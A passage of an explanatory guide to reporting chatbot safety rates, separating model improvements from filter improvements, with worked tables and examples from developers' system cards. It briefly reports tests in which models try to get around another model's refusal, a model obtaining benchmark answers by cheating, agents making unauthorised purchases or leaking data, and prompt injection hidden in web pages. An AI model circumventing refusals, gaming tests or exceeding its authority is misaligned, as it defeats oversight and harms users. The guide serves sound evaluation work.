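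The safest approach is to label a separate calibration sample of each system's visible replies, with the filter and replacement replies in place. The annotators also need to use the same rule for resolving disagreements in every sample. Among the replies that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, 13.3% were harmful by Lee, Moon and colleagues' final label, but 33.3% were judged harmful by at least one of the two annotators. If the rule differed between samples, the corrected rates could differ even if the replies were equally safe.

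## Reporting an improvement and checking someone else's report

Unless the developer reports how it measured the rates of inappropriate replies, readers can't tell how much of a fall comes from the model and how much from the filter.

### What to report

Suppose a developer tests the running example on 25,000 saved user messages. Both models draft a reply to each message with no filter, and both filters score every draft. The report should cover these items, here with invented entries:

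| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Chat 4.1 (old) and Chat 4.2 (new), with the same standing instructions and temperature |
| Filters | Filter 2 (old) and Filter 3 (new); both read the draft and the six messages before it, and neither screens the user's message |
| Thresholds | 0.50 (old) and 0.62 (new), chosen on separate data so that each filter wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable drafts |
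| After a block | The user sees a prepared message, which counts as an acceptable reply |
| Judge | Two trained annotators who don't know which system they are judging; a third settles disagreements |
| Baseline | Concurrent: both models answered the same messages in the same week |
| Messages | One from each of 25,000 randomly chosen users, in English, March 2026 |
| Dates | Drafts from 6 to 10 April 2026, labels from 13 April to 15 May |
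| Type of test | Replay of saved messages; no user saw these replies |

The results need counts as well as percentages. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate drafts | 500 (2.0%, 1.8% to 2.2%) | 250 (1.0%, 0.9% to 1.1%) |
| Inappropriate drafts that pass the old filter | 200 (0.80%, 0.70% to 0.92%) | 100 (0.40%, 0.33% to 0.49%) |
| Inappropriate drafts that pass the new filter | 50 (0.20%, 0.15% to 0.26%) | 25 (0.10%, 0.07% to 0.15%) |
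| False alarms with either filter | 1,225 of 24,500 (5.0%) | 1,238 of 24,750 (5.0%) |
| Replacement replies with the old filter | 1,525 (6.1%) | 1,388 (5.6%) |
| Replacement replies with the new filter | 1,675 (6.7%) | 1,463 (5.9%) |

Without the counts, a reader can't tell whether 0.10% means 25 replies in 25,000 or one in 1,000. One in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%.

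If the judge is a classifier or language model, the report should also give its version, exact prompt, sensitivity and specificity, and the number of human labels used to estimate each of the last two. It should include the corrected rate and interval from the method of Lee, Zeng and colleagues. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the date each model was scored and, where possible, its replies, so that others can rescore them.

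### Wording the three claims

The same results support a claim about the model, the filter or the whole system, and each is easy to overstate:

| Claim | Supported wording | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | With no filter, the new model wrote 250 inappropriate drafts in reply to 25,000 messages, compared with 500 for the old model. | The new model gives eight times fewer inappropriate replies. |
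| Filter | On the old model's drafts, the new filter blocked 450 of 500 inappropriate ones and the old filter blocked 300, and each wrongly blocked 5% of the acceptable ones. | The new filter cut inappropriate replies from 0.80% to 0.10%. |
| Whole system | With the new model and new filter, users would have seen 25 inappropriate replies to 25,000 messages, compared with 200 with the old model and old filter. | Our chatbot is now eight times safer. |

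The arithmetic in the misleading versions is correct, but the first two attribute the combined effect of the model and the filter to just one of them. "Eight times safer" also suggests that the result applies to long conversations and other languages, which the developer didn't test. The supported wording uses "would have seen" because this was a replay.

Developers sometimes need to report two of these claims together because they support different conclusions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the document published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards) compares the model's hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable on most of the tests without safeguards, but about equally capable with them. A reader who saw only the second result would not know that the model had become more capable.

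### When the filter or judge changes partway through a series

Many developers publish the same measure every month or with each release. When the filter or the judge changes, they can keep the series readable by rerunning the old system, publishing results under both versions for a while, or marking a break.

Rerunning the old model gives the cleanest comparison, if it is still available. If only the judge has changed, the developer can rescore stored replies instead.

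An overlap period is useful for a series based on live traffic, since the developer can't rerun last month's users. For a month, both filters score every draft, although only one of them decides what users see. People then label a sample of drafts, and the developer calculates the visible rate for each filter:

| Month | Visible rate, old filter | Visible rate, new filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
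| January | 0.81% | | |
| February | 0.79% | | |
| March | 0.80% | 0.20% | Both filters score the drafts |
| April | | 0.21% | New filter only |
| May | | 0.10% | New model |

The second figure for March shows that the filter accounts for almost all of the one-month drop from 0.80% to 0.21%, and that the new model's contribution came in May. Without that figure, readers might credit the model with the drop.

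When OpenAI changed its test prompts in 2025, its GPT-5 system card included results for both the older set and a new one based on real conversations. OpenAI said that it would soon stop publishing results for the older set, and that scores on the new set should be lower because its prompts are harder.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an older model's results on both the original and revised versions of a test. In the test, a second model refuses to let the tested model run a command, and OpenAI checks whether the tested model tries to get around the refusal. When OpenAI published the card on 3 September, the rate for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 5% of runs. OpenAI then slightly updated the test and ran the same model again, and the rate was 7.3%. Some of the difference may be chance, but comparing a new model's result on the updated test with the original 5% would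 mean using the wrong baseline.

Multiplying all older results by a single factor from an overlap, such as 7.3 ÷ 5, works only if the change affected every system in the same proportion. In the HELM benchmark, rescoring changed some models' toxicity rates but not others', so no single factor would have corrected the ranking.

If the developer can't rerun the comparison or overlap the old and new classifiers, it should mark a break in the data by leaving a gap in the chart line, stating what changed and when, and not calculating a percentage change across the gap. For models that nobody can rescore, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend labelling the old results as outdated or removing them.

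A break in comparability can also prevent a developer from checking its earlier forecasts, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) illustrates. OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will break its content rules by having the model rewrite the last reply in saved conversations. It had changed this method since the previous release, so it ran both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the new version and compared the results. It predicted, for instance, that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. That comparison is sound, but OpenAI described its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 as "not comparable" with the rates it later observed, so it could not check whether those forecasts had been right.

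Developers also correct results after publication. Anthropic improved its method of detecting cheating on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and found nine more answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had obtained in unintended ways. It marked them wrong without rerunning the test, lowered the published score from 74.72% to 74.01%, and listed both figures in a change log. It rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up, so the scores of the other single-agent set-ups may still include such answers.

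### How OpenAI and Anthropic report their results

The system cards for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, all from July to September 2026, use similar methods for their main tests of harmful requests:

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Filters in the main tests | Off | Off |
| Other conditions | Some tests with and without added instructions or safeguards | Main tests with and without the consumer website's instructions |
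| Earlier models | In the same tables, using their latest versions | In the same tables, with some results changed since earlier cards |
| Warning about older scores | Scores outside the table are generally not comparable | Results differ from earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates" |
| Confidence intervals in the main table | None for GPT-5.6 | Yes |

The results don't show how often users see harmful replies, because the filters were off and both companies choose difficult prompts for some of their tests.

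OpenAI's reasons for its warning include changes to its policies, graders and datasets. It also says that it merged its "harassment" and "hate" tests, and renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the test. The new table also uses the latest versions of earlier models. If OpenAI has updated GPT-5.5 since its release, the table compares GPT-5.6 with the current GPT-5.5, not the version that OpenAI launched. A change in GPT-5.5's score from one card to the next could come from the model, the grader or both.

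The wording of a metric can also change. The main measure in the GPT-5.6 card is the share of cases in which the model's output broke no rule. In the Astra card, OpenAI calls its main measure the "safe completion rate" and counts the model's actions as well as its responses.

The missing counts matter in the GPT-5.6 results. OpenAI reports that the new models performed about as well as earlier ones except on gore, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.800, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.708 and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra 0.600. The smallest number of prompts that fits all seven gore scores in the table is 65. If that is the true number and each prompt counted once, GPT-5.5 failed on 13 prompts, Sol on 19 and Terra on 26. Chance could easily explain Sol's lower score but is unlikely to explain Terra's.

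OpenAI writes in the same card's opening summary that Sol's cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. It acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users, but the summary doesn't include a false-alarm rate. OpenAI calls the new approach more conservative, so at least some of the increase probably comes from stricter blocking rather than more accurate classifiers.

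The most informative results in the Astra card come from simulated office work, in which a model can make unauthorised purchases or leak data. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions about when to ask the user for approval. The table gives the share of runs with a bad outcome:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
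| With the confirmation policy (the default for users) | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The table gives rates for both models with and without the policy. A comparison of models and filters needs the same four combinations, although the policy is not a filter. Sol's rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times Astra's with it. The policy prevented more than half of Sol's bad outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's. If OpenAI had published only Sol's rate without the policy (18.8%) and Astra's rate with it (3.0%), readers would have seen a sixfold improvement but could not have told how much came from the model and how much from the policy.

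The card also reports a test of attacks hidden in web pages and files. The estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra's "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is harder to interpret because neither the text nor the caption specifies whether Sol's safeguards were on. If they were off, the difference would include the effect of Astra's safeguards.

Anthropic publishes the rate of needless refusals next to the rate of harmful replies, which helps readers tell a safer model from a stricter one. Without the consumer website's instructions, Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 96.34% of harmful requests and Opus 4.8 to 97.46%. Anthropic describes Opus 5's result as slightly lower than those of recent models. The failure rates are 3.66% and 2.54%, so Opus 5 gave 44% more harmful responses. But it refused 0.09% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35%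 for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was therefore more willing to answer both kinds of request.

Anthropic attributed changes in earlier models' results to "routine evaluation updates" without specifying which prompts or graders changed. It gave more detail in its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, explaining that it had added policy areas and replaced a small subset of the prompts since Opus 4. The card lists both models in the same table.

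Readers also can't easily tell whether an earlier model was retested. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 has the same rates for Opus 5 as the July card, both with and without the website's instructions. A new run probably wouldn't reproduce both figures to two decimal places, so Anthropic probably reused the July results. That is reasonable if the prompts and the grader stayed the same, but it means the baseline was measured earlier than the new model's rates.

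The Opus 5 card is also confusing about its default conditions. In the introduction, Anthropic says that all tests "include safeguards" unless it specifies otherwise. The previous sentence contrasts this with a version of the model that has no safeguards of any kind, so "safeguards" may mean safety training rather than filters. In the chapter on harmful requests, Anthropic then says that the production safeguards were off.

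For cybersecurity, Anthropic tested the filters themselves, measuring the share of harmful examples that each model's safeguards flagged and the share of purely defensive work that they blocked. Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as many harmful examples as Fable 5's and blocked much less defensive work. That is good evidence of a better trade-off for users on this material. But Anthropic had also changed the rules to let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 may not do. The drop in blocked searches of this kind therefore reflects the new rules and doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate.

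### Checking an incomplete report

Suppose a developer announces that a new model has cut inappropriate replies from 1.0% to 0.2%. The developer also mentions a new filter with a miss rate of 20%, compared with 50% for the old one.

The new filter misses two fifths as many inappropriate drafts, so it would have reduced the visible rate to 1.0% × 20% ÷ 50%, or 0.4%, with no change to the model. The rate actually fell to 0.2%, which leaves a halving for the model. In general:

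model's improvement = (old visible rate ÷ new visible rate) × (new miss rate ÷ old miss rate)

Here that is 5 × 0.4, or a factor of two. The calculation depends on the new filter missing 20% of the *new* model's inappropriate drafts. Developers often measure a filter on an older model's drafts or on a public dataset, and the miss rate on the new model's drafts may be different:

| New filter's miss rate on the new model's drafts | New model's raw rate | Improvement from the old model's 2.0% |
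|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | None |
| 20% | 1.0% | Twofold |
| 40% | 0.5% | Fourfold |

If the miss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the published figures are consistent with anything from no improvement (at 10%) to a new model that writes a quarter as many inappropriate replies as the old one (at 40%). If the miss rate were below 10%, the new model would be worse than the old one.

Small samples widen the range further. If the measured rate fell from 50 inappropriate replies in 5,000 to 10 in 5,000, the 95% confidence interval for that fivefold fall is about 2.5-fold to 9.9-fold. Even if both miss rates are exactly right, the model's improvement could then be anything from almost none to nearly fourfold.

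When a report mentions a new filter but gives no miss rates, a reader can still work out how much better the filter would have to be to explain the whole fall in the inappropriate-response rate. Here, the new filter's miss rate would have to be a fifth of the old filter's. That is a large improvement but not an implausible one, since the newer filter in the 2020 BlenderBot tests had about a quarter of the older one's miss rate.

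The share of drafts that the new filter blocked can sometimes show whether the new model wrote fewer inappropriate drafts than the old one. The old model's raw rate was at least 1.0%, because that share of its replies was inappropriate even after filtering. The new model's raw rate is at most its visible rate of 0.2% plus the share of its drafts that the filter blocked, which would be the total if every blocked draft was inappropriate. If the filter blocked 0.5% of drafts, the new model's raw rate is at most 0.7%, which is lower than the old model's whatever the miss rates were. If the filter blocked 6%, the limit is 6.2%, and the new model could be better or worse.

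This check ignores sampling error and works only if both models answered comparable messages, both visible rates include replacement replies in the denominator, and the filter doesn't screen users' messages before the model writes a draft. If the check is inconclusive, the most useful figure to request from the developer is each model's raw rate on the same messages.
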